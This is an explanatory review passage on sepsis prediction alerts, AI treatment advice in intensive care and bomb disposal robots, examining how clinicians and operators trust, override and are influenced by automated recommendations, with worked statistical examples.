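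The evaluation of the new version has two weaknesses. Clinicians could see its alerts, which may have influenced the orders used to define sepsis, although the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the hospitals adopted the new version. The researchers also did not report separate results for intensive care, and earlier research suggests that such models work better in emergency departments. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

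### How clinicians came to trust TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which also estimates sepsis risk from patient records. Its results look much better than those of Epic's model. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) gives figures from five hospitals.

| | Epic, original version | Epic, second version | TREWS |
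|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 60% (set by the researchers) | 82% |
| Alerts or flagged patients per 100 visits | 18 | about 5–19 | about 7 |
| Share with sepsis | 12% | 13–26% | 38% of the alerts that clinicians evaluated |

The comparison somewhat favors TREWS. Its 38% is the share of alerts that clinicians confirmed after seeing them, whereas the test of Epic's model used fixed criteria. TREWS also alerted only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, which is an easier task than predicting sepsis in a patient without one.

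Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of TREWS alerts, and for 73% within three hours. According to Henry and colleagues, users respond to only 6–45% of alerts from most such systems. The researchers interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at one of the hospitals in 2018 and 2019 to find out why clinicians used TREWS.

None of the 20 fully understood how the software worked, and some wrongly believed that it only compared measurements with fixed limits. They still trusted it because they had seen how it behaved with different patients, heard colleagues recommend it and learned how others had tested it. They could also question the developers and have the alerts adjusted. It helped that the hospital's previous sepsis alert had kept flagging patients after a physician had ruled sepsis out.

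Clinicians still wanted to check each alert at the bedside. The developers had delayed the alerts for this reason, giving up some advance warning so that clinicians would have something to verify. When interviewers asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, they mentioned trials, or seeing a patient develop sepsis after somebody had dismissed the alert. Several worried that colleagues would let the software decide and stop assessing patients themselves.

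Henry and colleagues caution that such a warm reception may not be typical. The clinicians had unusual influence over the design, and the interviews covered one hospital. One author is affiliated with Bayesian Health, which sells clinical AI software.

### Did prompt confirmation save lives?

A companion study by Adams and colleagues (2022) examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences in the patients' condition, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

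The lower death rate among patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly does not show that quick confirmation saved lives, because clinicians did not choose at random which alerts to confirm quickly. They probably recognised typical cases sooner than puzzling ones, and puzzling cases may be more dangerous whatever anyone does about the alert. Suppose 1,000 patients have clear signs and a 10% risk of death, another 1,000 have confusing signs and a 20% risk, and confirmation has no effect on either risk. If clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the clear cases and 40% of the confusing ones, about 13% of the promptly confirmed patients will die, compared with 17.5% of the others.

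| | Clear cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 800 | 400 | 160 | 13.3% |
| Confirmed late or never | 200 | 600 | 140 | 17.5% |

Mortality is 4.2 points lower in the first group even though confirming the alert had no effect. Statistical adjustment can remove such a difference only if the records show which cases were confusing. Staffing creates the same problem, because a unit with enough nurses may both answer alerts sooner and give better care in other ways. The result could still reflect a real benefit, since earlier confirmation can lead to earlier antibiotics.

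Randomly deciding which units receive warnings largely avoids this problem. *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care* (Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues, 2024) reported that only a few AI algorithms had improved clinicians' performance or patients' outcomes in clinical studies. Two large trials in 2025 had encouraging results. Rossetti and colleagues randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems. Half received warnings from CONCERN, software that looks for signs of worry in how nurses record their observations. Patients in those units had a 36% lower risk of death at any given time during their stay. They also had a 25% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Such transfers would normally count as a bad outcome, but they may be how the warnings helped.

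Arabi and colleagues introduced an electronic sepsis alert in random order across 45 wards in Saudi Arabia and found a 15% relative reduction in hospital deaths within 90 days. The alert used a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, all of which a nurse can check at the bedside. Neither trial tested Epic's model or TREWS. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether the second version of Epic's model reduced deaths and call for research on that question.

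## Accepting or rejecting treatment advice in intensive care

After a warning has led staff to diagnose sepsis, they must still decide how to treat it. Sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that the organs no longer get enough blood. Clinicians raise the pressure with fluids through a vein, vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels) or both. Giving too much fluid can cause it to collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Guidelines generally recommend giving fluids first but leave much of the dosing and timing to the clinician.

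A nurse can quickly find out whether an asystole alarm is true, but nobody can check a dose recommended by software this way. Even after the patient recovers or dies, there is no way to see what another dose would have done. Experts also often disagree about the right treatment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave American critical care physicians six difficult cases, each with 14 to 16 possible plans. Without advice, the physicians between them chose nearly eight different plans per case on average.

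A clinician can also accept part of a recommendation. They may give the vasopressor but not the fluid, halve the dose, or wait an hour to see whether the patient improves. Simple compliance rates do not capture these decisions.

### Learning doses from past patients

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from rewards and penalties which action is best in each situation. Such software usually learns by trial and error, but that would be dangerous with patients, so the AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care stays at one American hospital.

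The researchers divided each stay into four-hour periods. They used 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to sort the patient's condition in each period into one of 750 states. They combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor to give 25 treatment options. They assigned a reward for survival and a penalty for death.

The software then used the records to estimate how often each option led from one state to another, and calculated the option's value from these frequencies. Suppose an option leads to a state worth 80 points in 70% of cases and to one worth −20 in the other 30%. Its value is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × (−20) = 50. The software repeated these calculations until it had found the highest-value option for each state. The resulting set of recommendations is called a policy.

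Komorowski and colleagues tested the policy on the records of 79,073 stays in 128 other intensive care units. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the treatment clinicians had given. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients had received. It would have kept patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, up from 17%.

Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the recommendations. As with the prompt confirmation of TREWS alerts, this may only mean that patients with a typical illness were more likely both to receive the recommended dose and to survive.

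### Why records alone cannot show whether the advice is good

The estimate of 84.5 describes what would have happened under treatment that many of the patients never received. To calculate it, the researchers gave more weight to stays in which clinicians had acted as the policy would have:

weight of a stay = product, over all its decisions, of (probability that the policy chooses the treatment given ÷ probability that clinicians choose it)

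estimated value = sum of (weight × outcome) ÷ sum of weights

Clinicians' treatment decisions seldom match a policy throughout a long stay. Stays in the original data lasted an average of about 14 four-hour periods. If clinicians agreed with a policy in 80% of periods, independently each time, they would agree with it throughout only about 4% of stays of that length (0.8¹⁴). A database of thousands of patients may therefore contain few whose treatment shows what the policy would do.

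The few patients whose actual treatment matched a policy's advice may also be unusually healthy. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns that a policy of never treating critical patients could get a misleadingly high score. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and receive no drugs, and 2% of them die. The other 400 are severely ill and receive drugs, and 30% of them die. Overall mortality is 13.2%. A policy of never giving drugs matches only the 600 untreated patients, so its estimated mortality is 2%, although following it would probably kill many of the other 400.

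Critics raised this problem with the AI Clinician in 2019, noting that a policy of giving no drugs often scored higher than the clinicians. In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the score for giving no drugs reflects only the healthiest patients. They argued that their policy did not benefit from the same bias, because it recommended more vasopressor than clinicians had given. This shows that the AI Clinician had not simply learned to withhold treatment, but not that its score was accurate. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that little can be inferred from records where the policy and the clinicians differ, which are the cases where advice could change treatment. They also wrote that the system was nowhere near ready to recommend doses for real patients.

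*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites another criticism, made in 2019, that this kind of learning may favour dangerous treatments for the sickest patients. Many of these patients die whatever anyone does, so common treatments have reliably poor results, whereas a rare treatment may look good because a few patients happened to survive it. Komorowski and colleagues had tried to prevent this by excluding treatments that clinicians seldom used. The recommended option matched more than 5% of clinicians' decisions in 513 of the 750 states, and a smaller share in the other 237.

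The comparison can also be unfair to clinicians. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) explains that the calculation treats clinicians as if they chose at random among the treatments they use in a given state. Suppose the software puts two patients in the same state, but the physician can see that one has fluid in the lungs. The physician gives fluid only to the other, and both do well. The calculation treats the physician's choice as random. Clinicians who know more than the software may therefore get better results than their estimated score suggests.

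### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records and tested it with 24 intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system. Each clinician reviewed the records of four real patients while thinking aloud. They decided whether to start or increase fluids, reduce or stop them, or leave them unchanged, and made the same choice for vasopressors. The researchers chose patients for whom the software's advice differed from what clinicians had usually done.

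The clinicians saw the patients in random order, but they all received the types of advice in the same order. They had no advice for the first patient and a written recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced how the software classified the patient. For the fourth, a different chart compared five possible treatments and showed how often clinicians had chosen each.

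Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart of measurements than when they saw the written recommendation alone. They also rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. The chart of treatments brought smaller gains that were not statistically significant. Because clinicians always saw the charts after the written recommendation alone, some of the improvement may have come from growing familiarity with the software.

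The explanations had little effect on what clinicians decided. Their choices matched the advice about 42% of the time, whether or not it came with a chart, compared with 33% when they had seen no advice. With 24 decisions per condition, the difference is roughly ten matches instead of eight, which is weak evidence about whether advice increased agreement.

Even the 42% match rate, about 30 of the 72 decisions made with the software, overstates the influence of the advice. Judging from what the clinicians said as they worked, they changed a plan to match the advice completely in only 12 decisions. In the other matches, they mostly seem to have reached the same answer themselves. The researchers found no influence on 45 of the 72 decisions.

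They sorted the clinicians into four groups:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It never changed their decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | They weighed its parts and sometimes adopted only some of them |
| Consider | 3 | They either accepted it completely or decided for themselves |
| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

Only the three clinicians in the "consider" group simply accepted or rejected advice, which is how most earlier research assumed people behave. Negotiation was the most common pattern. For example, one clinician agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. A system that immediately compared orders with advice would have counted this as a rejection. Seniority did not seem to explain the patterns, since both clinicians in the "trust" group were senior physicians.

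Some clinicians ignored the advice and kept their original treatment plan, but the advice still took up their time and made them less sure of the plan.

Some of the clinicians' reasons for rejecting advice had little to do with their general trust in software. Eleven of the 24 wanted bedside information that the software lacked, such as the results of an ultrasound scan or a leg-raise test, which shows whether a patient is likely to respond to fluid. The software's doses also looked odd. One of its middle options was 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which a clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". This option was so small because the researchers had divided past doses into equally common ranges, and most four-hour periods involved little fluid.

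### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

In the 2023 study, nobody could say which recommendations were wrong. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the advice themselves and making some of it dangerous. They brought 38 intensive care physicians, one at a time, into a simulated unit in London with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher.

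Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. They examined each patient, prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw the advice and then prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. This question separates advice physicians merely disagree with from advice they consider dangerous.

Four of the six recommendations were safe. The two unsafe ones involved extreme doses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. Other specialists had checked that the scenarios were credible. The physicians believed the advice came from software that had performed well on past records but had not been tested on current patients.

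| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 152 | 76 |
| Physician would stop the treatment | 29% | 83% |
| Physician would stop it or asked for a second opinion | not given | 92% |
| Asked for a second opinion after seeing the advice | 36% | 57% |

According to the paper's abstract, physicians "rejected" 92% of unsafe advice and 29% of safe advice. But the 92% includes physicians who only asked for senior help and did not stop the treatment. The 29% excludes such physicians, so the fair comparison is with 83%. Physicians had asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so some of the later requests may have had nothing to do with the advice.

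If stopping unsafe advice counts as a hit and stopping safe advice as a false alarm, the physicians' sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5 and their threshold (c) about −0.2. They could tell the two kinds of advice apart fairly well and leaned slightly towards stopping. They still let through about one unsafe recommendation in six, even though the doses were extreme and they had no time pressure. Subtler errors would probably be harder to catch. Festor and colleagues compare the unsafe advice in their study to the errors of language models, which can also come without warning and be worded as confidently as correct answers.

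Stopping a dangerous treatment did not always protect physicians from its influence. The researchers measured influence as

(final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose).

An influence of 0 means that the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. If a physician plans a dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18, the influence is 0.2. Influence did not differ reliably between safe and unsafe advice. But unsafe doses were often far from the physician's own, so even a small influence could change the prescription substantially. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. In at least one scenario, the shift seemed to come mainly from physicians who also asked for help, so a senior colleague might have corrected it.

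Junior physicians asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior physicians. Juniors stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations, but the difference was not reliable. If juniors depend on senior help to deal with doubtful advice, the safeguard is weaker when no senior colleague is free.

For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. The decision stayed the same in 36 of 38 cases. In the other two, junior physicians who had intended to stop the treatment agreed to let it go ahead. With so few cases, the true rate of such reversals could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. The scripts also covered only attempts to talk a physician out of a correct override. In a real unit, an experienced nurse might more often point out that the advice is dangerous.

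### Where the physicians looked

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that the physicians looked at the software's screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice.

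The screen showed four explanations beside each recommendation, including a list of the patient data that had most influenced the advice and the predicted effect on mortality. If explanations help physicians detect bad advice, physicians might study them more when the advice looks wrong. Fixations on an explanation averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants to rule out a real increase. Only six of the 19 participants were senior physicians, a smaller share than in the full group.

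The physicians rated the usefulness of the explanations 3.2 out of 4 overall, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more. Like the screeners' trust questionnaires, these ratings were a poor guide to behavior.

Festor and colleagues also found that physicians did not look back at the chart, monitor or patient more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They may not have checked the unsafe advice, or they may not have needed to look again because they had just examined the patient. A physician who remembers that the patient's heart valves leak can recognise a dangerous dose without rereading the chart.

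### How bad advice can still be useful

The 2026 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues suggests that physicians sometimes turn poor advice into something better, whereas only accepting or rejecting it could at best avoid harm. The experiment used a newer model than the AI Clinician. In past records, the model's recommendations appeared better than clinicians' treatment overall, but not in some groups of complex cases, and the experiment used only complex cases.

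Five sepsis experts rated every possible plan for each case. The researchers then randomly assigned 228 physicians to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice.

| Type of advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
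| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. They also did reliably better than those who saw options to avoid. Their advantage over physicians without advice could have been due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the software improved decisions.

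Physicians who saw several options tended to choose one of them, whether or not the options were good. The researchers had expected the less direct formats to protect physicians from bad advice by leaving them more freedom. Some physicians were frustrated that the software gave similar support to opposing treatments.

To see how physicians used a single recommendation, the researchers placed the plans on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose exactly that plan 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who had not seen it. They chose it about as often when it was poor as when it was good, which is a sign of over-reliance. But they were more likely to choose a neighbouring plan when the advice was poor, and in those cases a neighbouring plan was far more likely to be optimal than one further away. The researchers call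 this advice adaptation. The study used only six cases, so the result may depend partly on how often the best plan happened to be next to the recommended one.

For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues followed six intensive care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud about four complex patients, three of them with some form of software support. One patient was short of breath and had probably received too much fluid. Of the 19 physicians whose screen mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, 12 considered them and nine of those prescribed them. One of the six physicians working without software considered them. Mentioning a treatment could matter even if the software did not recommend it.

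Rejecting advice could also improve a physician's reasoning. When the software favoured giving another patient neither fluids nor vasopressors, one physician looked for reasons to disagree and came to suspect a kind of kidney failure caused by liver disease, which gave them a specific reason to use a vasopressor. Other physicians gave a small amount of fluid partly to test how the patient would respond, so comparing that amount with a recommended treatment dose ignores part of its purpose.

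Accepting advice did not necessarily show trust either. All six physicians who saw a direct recommendation for the breathless patient accepted it, but it matched what most of their colleagues thought anyway.

### What an override rate can mean

Clinicians can override most recommendations and still be influenced by them. In the 2026 experiment with 228 physicians, those shown a single recommendation overrode it 73% of the time, but 60% of their decisions were either the recommended plan or one next to it, compared with 41% among physicians who had not seen it. The advice was optimal in less than a third of cases, so a high override rate, which hospitals can easily measure, is not necessarily a sign of distrust.

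The share of recommendations that physicians stop also depends on how often the advice is unsafe. In the London simulation, physicians would have stopped about 107 of the 228 recommendations, or 47%. A third of the advice was unsafe, far more than any hospital should tolerate. If only 5% had been unsafe and the physicians had judged each kind of advice exactly as before, they would have stopped 32%. The drop would be due entirely to safer advice, with no change in trust. Only 13% of the stopped recommendations would then have been unsafe, so a manager might wrongly conclude that the physicians had become too suspicious.

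Suppose three units each receive 100 recommendations and override 50 of them:

| Unit | Good advice | Good advice overridden | Bad advice overridden | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Clinicians in intensive care units A, B and C all override 50% of the software's treatment advice. Those in unit A reject advice regardless of its quality, which fits distrust. Unit B has poor software, but its clinicians have excellent judgement. Unit C uses the same software as unit B, but its clinicians cannot tell good advice from bad.

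The table also omits cases where the software lacks information that the clinician has. A recommendation may be reasonable given the software's data but wrong for a patient whose ultrasound shows a failing heart. Giving the software the ultrasound result might solve this problem, while training clinicians to trust the software more would make it worse. Some overrides make little difference because the clinician replaces one good plan with another.

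To tell these explanations apart, a hospital would have to record more than the final order:

| What to record | What it would help to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Whether the clinician saw the advice | Rejecting advice from not noticing it |
| The clinician's plan before seeing the advice | Influence from coincidental agreement |
| Recommended and actual doses, with later changes | Rejection from partial or delayed acceptance |
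| Bedside findings that the software lacked | Missing information from distrust |
| The clinician's reason and their trust in this recommendation | Doubt about the software from doubt about one dose |
| Expert ratings of both plans, made without knowing which was the clinician's | Good judgement from needless overrides |

The experts should rate the advice twice, first seeing only the software's data and then everything the clinician knew. A poor rating both times suggests a fault in the software, while a good rating followed by a poor one suggests that the software lacked information the clinician had. Because experts disagree about how to treat sepsis, they should be able to rate several plans as acceptable, as the panel in the 2026 experiment could.

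Writing down a plan before seeing the advice would take up time that clinicians need for patients, so a hospital might ask them to do it for only a random sample of decisions.

Even these records would not show whether the advice saves lives. Finding that out would require a randomised trial. As Sivaraman and colleagues discuss in their 2023 study, clinicians want evidence from trials before they trust the software, but a trial in which they rarely follow its advice would show little about what the advice could achieve. Requiring them to follow it would solve this problem, but would also remove the check that stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations in London.

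## Directing and taking over a bomb disposal robot

A robot under pure remote control is a tool that makes no judgements, so the technician has none to overrule, unlike a physician who rejects a recommended dose. The technician still depends on the robot, though, and can trust it too much or too little.

### A robot that decides nothing

A radio link or cable carries pictures from the robot's cameras to the technician and commands back to the robot. A picture that arrives late, or comes from a camera pointing the wrong way, can mislead the technician even when the robot is working properly.

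For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb disposal personnel about the robots they used every day. One Army technician described losing the connection for two or three seconds and no longer knowing where the robot was or which way it faced. She would stop, turn the cameras until she had her bearings, and start again. Others had driven robots that spun in circles for no reason they could find, or that swerved and knocked things over.

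The technician turns the cameras to check one view against another, which is a form of validation. Sending the robot does not always spare a person the walk to the package. A team leader told Carpenter that somebody might have to fetch a robot that had got stuck or lost its connection. Even an unreliable robot may be worth sending, since one that fails on one trip in five still spares a person four walks out of five. Sending it is harder to justify if a failed attempt leaves the package more dangerous than before.

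Yagoda (2013) warns in *You Want Me to Use THAT Robot?* that high trust may also lead people to use a robot that nobody has configured properly for a high-risk task.

Recent purchases suggest that remote control will remain important. Fletcher (2026), in *US Navy, Marines to get L3Harris robots for bomb disposal missions*, reports an order for 34 large T7 robots, due for delivery in 2026. The US Air Force bought 170 in 2021. The T7's operator makes the decisions, aided by several cameras, controls that vibrate to give a sense of touch, and an arm that can lift nearly 300 pounds (about 135 kg).

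Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, give three reasons why robots in hazardous work have so little autonomy. The surroundings are disordered and changing, the work needs human judgement, and organisations for which a mistake would have serious consequences distrust autonomous systems. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, operators drove robots entirely by remote control even though the robots had some autonomous functions.

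### Names, mascots and lost robots

All of Carpenter's interviewees defined a robot as a tool or a machine. Many also gave their robots names. One talked to a robot called Elly while working with it, and another named his Fido because he looked after it like a dog. Some described the robot as an extension of their hands, and one said you could recognise an operator's attitude from the way the robot worked.

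When a robot blew up, a Navy technician felt anger, some sadness, and relief that the explosion had not hit a person. An Army technician said that if his colleagues felt anything towards their robots, it was mostly anger and frustration. Carpenter calls this mixture of reliance, irritation and affection the "robot accommodation dilemma".

Attachment differs from trust, because a technician can be fond of an unreliable robot or rely on one without caring about it. Attachment would affect safety if a technician spared a favourite robot and took the risk instead. Interviewees said that danger to the robot did not affect their decisions. One of them first answered "yes and no", explaining that he would always send the robot before a person, but that each robot had its own quirks and losing a familiar one meant learning to handle another. That practical concern could influence a technician's choice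 even without any affection for the robot.

These are people's accounts of their own decisions, and Carpenter did not watch them choose between sending a robot and walking up to the device themselves. She cautions that the sample was small and that the findings may not hold for bomb disposal personnel in general. She also found little information on whether treating robots socially affected decisions or mission outcomes.

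There is little else to compare with her interviews. For *Technology Trust* (2021), Anderson and Mun spoke informally to a small group of serving personnel and veterans who had used technology that could injure them if it failed. These users wanted hands-on experience with a system, gave equal weight to its reputation within the team, and preferred simple, older equipment. Some had been seriously injured when technology failed, which Anderson and Mun note as a possible source of bias. In an earlier slide presentation, they identified the interviewees as bomb disposal technicians and noted the lack of data on trust in technology in high-threat military settings.

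Anderson (2021), in a dissertation also called *Technology Trust*, then tested how people responded to three systems with different degrees of automation. In high-risk scenarios, people did not come to trust a system without operational information about it, and the degree of automation made no difference. But he measured trust by how useful and easy to use a system seemed and whether people intended to use it, so the result concerns willingness to adopt a robot and doesn't show whether its users would notice its mistakes.

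### Adding autonomy in steps

Designers can add autonomy to a remote-controlled robot in small steps. They may start with an arm that keeps its gripper level or returns to a stored position at the press of a button. Each further step changes what the operator has to check and how they take over.

| What the robot does itself | What the operator can check | What taking over requires | What a late takeover may cost |
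|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the gripper level or moves the arm to a stored position | Whether anything stands in the arm's way | Stopping the arm and steering it by hand | The arm hits the package or part of the robot |
| Drives to a chosen point | The planned route on the map and the ground on camera | Knowing where the robot is, which way it faces and what has gone wrong | The robot gets stuck, tips over or goes too close |
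| Grasps a chosen object | The planned movement and the object's position on camera | Knowing what the gripper touches and whether it carries any weight | The object shifts or falls |
| Recognises ordnance | The image behind each detection, or data from another sensor | Rejecting the label before anyone acts on it | Somebody enters ground that the software wrongly passed as clear |

For a moving robot, the cost of delay is partly a matter of arithmetic:

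distance moved before stopping = speed × (picture delay + operator's reaction time + command delay) + stopping distance.

Suppose the two delays add up to half a second, the operator needs 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and react, and the machine stops as soon as the command arrives. An arm moving at 5 cm per second will travel another 10 cm, which may be the whole gap between the gripper and a package. A vehicle moving at 50 cm per second will travel another metre. If the link fails for three seconds while the arm is moving, the arm will travel a further 15 cm unless designers have made it stop when the signal drops. Stopping is the cautious choice, but a robot that can drive itself back into radio range may spare someone from having to walk out to it.

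Shared control, in its simplest form, blends two commands:

movement = (1 − a) × operator's command + a × software's command,

where a is the software's share, between 0 and 1. If the operator pushes the arm forward at 10 cm per second, the software detects an obstacle and commands it to stop, and a is 0.5, the arm will advance at 5 cm per second. This may prevent a collision or soften it. But the operator, who feels only that the arm is sluggish, may push harder, and then has to work out whether the cause is the software, the link or something touching the arm.

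### Driving to a chosen point

Researchers have studied driving more than any other part of robot work, though seldom with bomb technicians. *How training and experience affect the benefits of autonomy* (2008) summarises one exception, an experiment at Idaho National Laboratory. The experiment simulated the response to a dirty bomb, an explosive that scatters radioactive material, and compared three ways of controlling a robot. All three groups of users did best when the software mapped the area and traced the radioactive plume while they clicked on places for the robot to go.

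Bomb disposal personnel, who had experience of both robots and such incidents, did best overall. A civil response team that knew the task but had no robot training gained most from the autonomy, and nuclear engineers with no experience of robots or such incidents gained least. This suggests that the software could replace some driving skill but not an understanding of the job. But the most successful method combined mapping, plume tracing and click-to-drive control, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison which of them helped.

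*I call shotgun!* describes a search task in which more than 100 novices also did better when the robot drove and they gave it only occasional directions. The operator of such a robot must decide when its difficulties justify stepping in.

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied this decision with 27 people and four simulated tunnels. Five participants had substantial experience, eleven had some and eleven had little or none. Everyone watched the same recordings of a robot exploring on its own, and could intervene once per tunnel by giving it a new point to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to see what would have happened.

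Novices stepped in earliest, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. Experienced operators gave it more time to free itself, and when they took over, it explored more ground than it would have alone. Novices' interventions did not reliably help, and some made matters worse. In one tunnel, the robot did better without human help. The planned mistake there was for the robot to revisit a long tunnel instead of exploring a short new one, and few people noticed it.

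Operators' confidence was a poor sign of who should take over. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as experienced operators (6.8), while those with intermediate experience averaged 4.2. Eight of the 27 participants gave no usable rating, and only five were experienced operators. Each person made four runs, but the analysis appears to treat all 108 runs as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

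The experienced operators' patience makes sense when a stuck robot loses only time. Suppose waiting has an 80% chance of saving two minutes and a 1% chance of letting the robot knock over a suspect package. The expected saving is 1.6 minutes. If the team considers a knock as bad as a five-hour delay, the expected loss is three minutes, which is more than the saving, so the operator should step in. In an empty tunnel, where there is no package to knock over, the operator should wait.

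Operators can learn how long to wait before intervening by watching a robot work. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson et al., 2022) reports interviews with operators after 16 search and rescue missions with real robots. The operators managed the robots closely at first and gradually came to trust their autonomy. Their trust grew faster once they had watched the robots complete courses similar to the ones they had run themselves, without help. One operator suggested using such demonstrations to introduce new team members. A bomb disposal team could do the same on a training ground, as long as the demonstrations included the robot's failures as well as its successes.

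A robot's correct action may also look wrong to its operator, such as when it leaves its route to avoid an obstacle the operator can't see. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, gave 82 people a virtual military mission in which a robot left the planned path. Trust in the robot fell when it gave no reason for the detour but stayed stable when it did. The researchers point out that a person who does not understand a sound detour may take control needlessly.

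### When the software can take control too

In these arrangements, only the human can decide to take over. Under mixed-initiative control, the software can also switch the robot between remote control and autonomous driving. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin built a switch of this kind, which compares the robot's actual speed towards its goal with the speed a route planner calculates for ideal conditions. If the robot stays too far below that speed for too long, the software can take over from a distracted human, or hand control back when the autonomous driving is performing poorly.

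In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021), Chiou, McCabe and colleagues tested how people came to view this switch. Twenty students and staff at a British university each drove a simulated robot through a disaster site to a victim and back five times. Ten of them controlled all switching between the two ways of driving, while for the other ten the software could switch too. During each run, the researchers disturbed the robot's distance sensor for 30 seconds and, at another time, distracted the operator for 30 seconds with puzzles about rotated shapes. After each run, participants rated several statements from 1 to 5.

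| Average rating | Human alone switches: first run | Human alone switches: fifth run | Both can switch: first run | Both can switch: fifth run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 4.35 | 4.55 | 4.60 | 4.90 |
| Trust in oneself | 4.15 | 4.70 | 3.75 | 4.50 |
| Shared understanding | 4.25 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.80 |

Trust ratings rose by similar amounts in both groups, though the increases were statistically reliable only in the group with mixed-initiative control. Average trust also did not differ reliably between the groups, so the results do not show that mixed-initiative control builds trust faster. Ratings started so close to the maximum that they had little room to rise.

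The experiment also cannot show whether trust was well calibrated, because the researchers kept the disturbances about equally severe in every run and participants never had a reason to trust the robot less. Trust ratings did not reliably correlate with how much people used autonomous driving, which both groups used nearly 80% of the time. People who felt that they and the mixed-initiative robot understood each other finished faster and switched less often, but this is weak evidence because the group had only ten people.

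Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin measured performance in two other experiments. In the first, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze. They took 374 seconds on average when both they and the software could switch control modes, compared with 419 seconds when only they could. They also found the work less demanding when the software could switch too. However, they had done the human-only runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the gain. When both could switch, the software made only about 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run.

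In the second experiment, 12 people used a real robot to search in a university building for hazard signs and for soft toys that represented victims. This time the order of the conditions varied from person to person.

| Who could switch | Average time | Switches by anyone | Switches by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (remote control only) | 366 s | – | – |
| Human alone | 328 s | 9.1 | – |
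| Human and software | 350 s | 15.1 | 3.4 |

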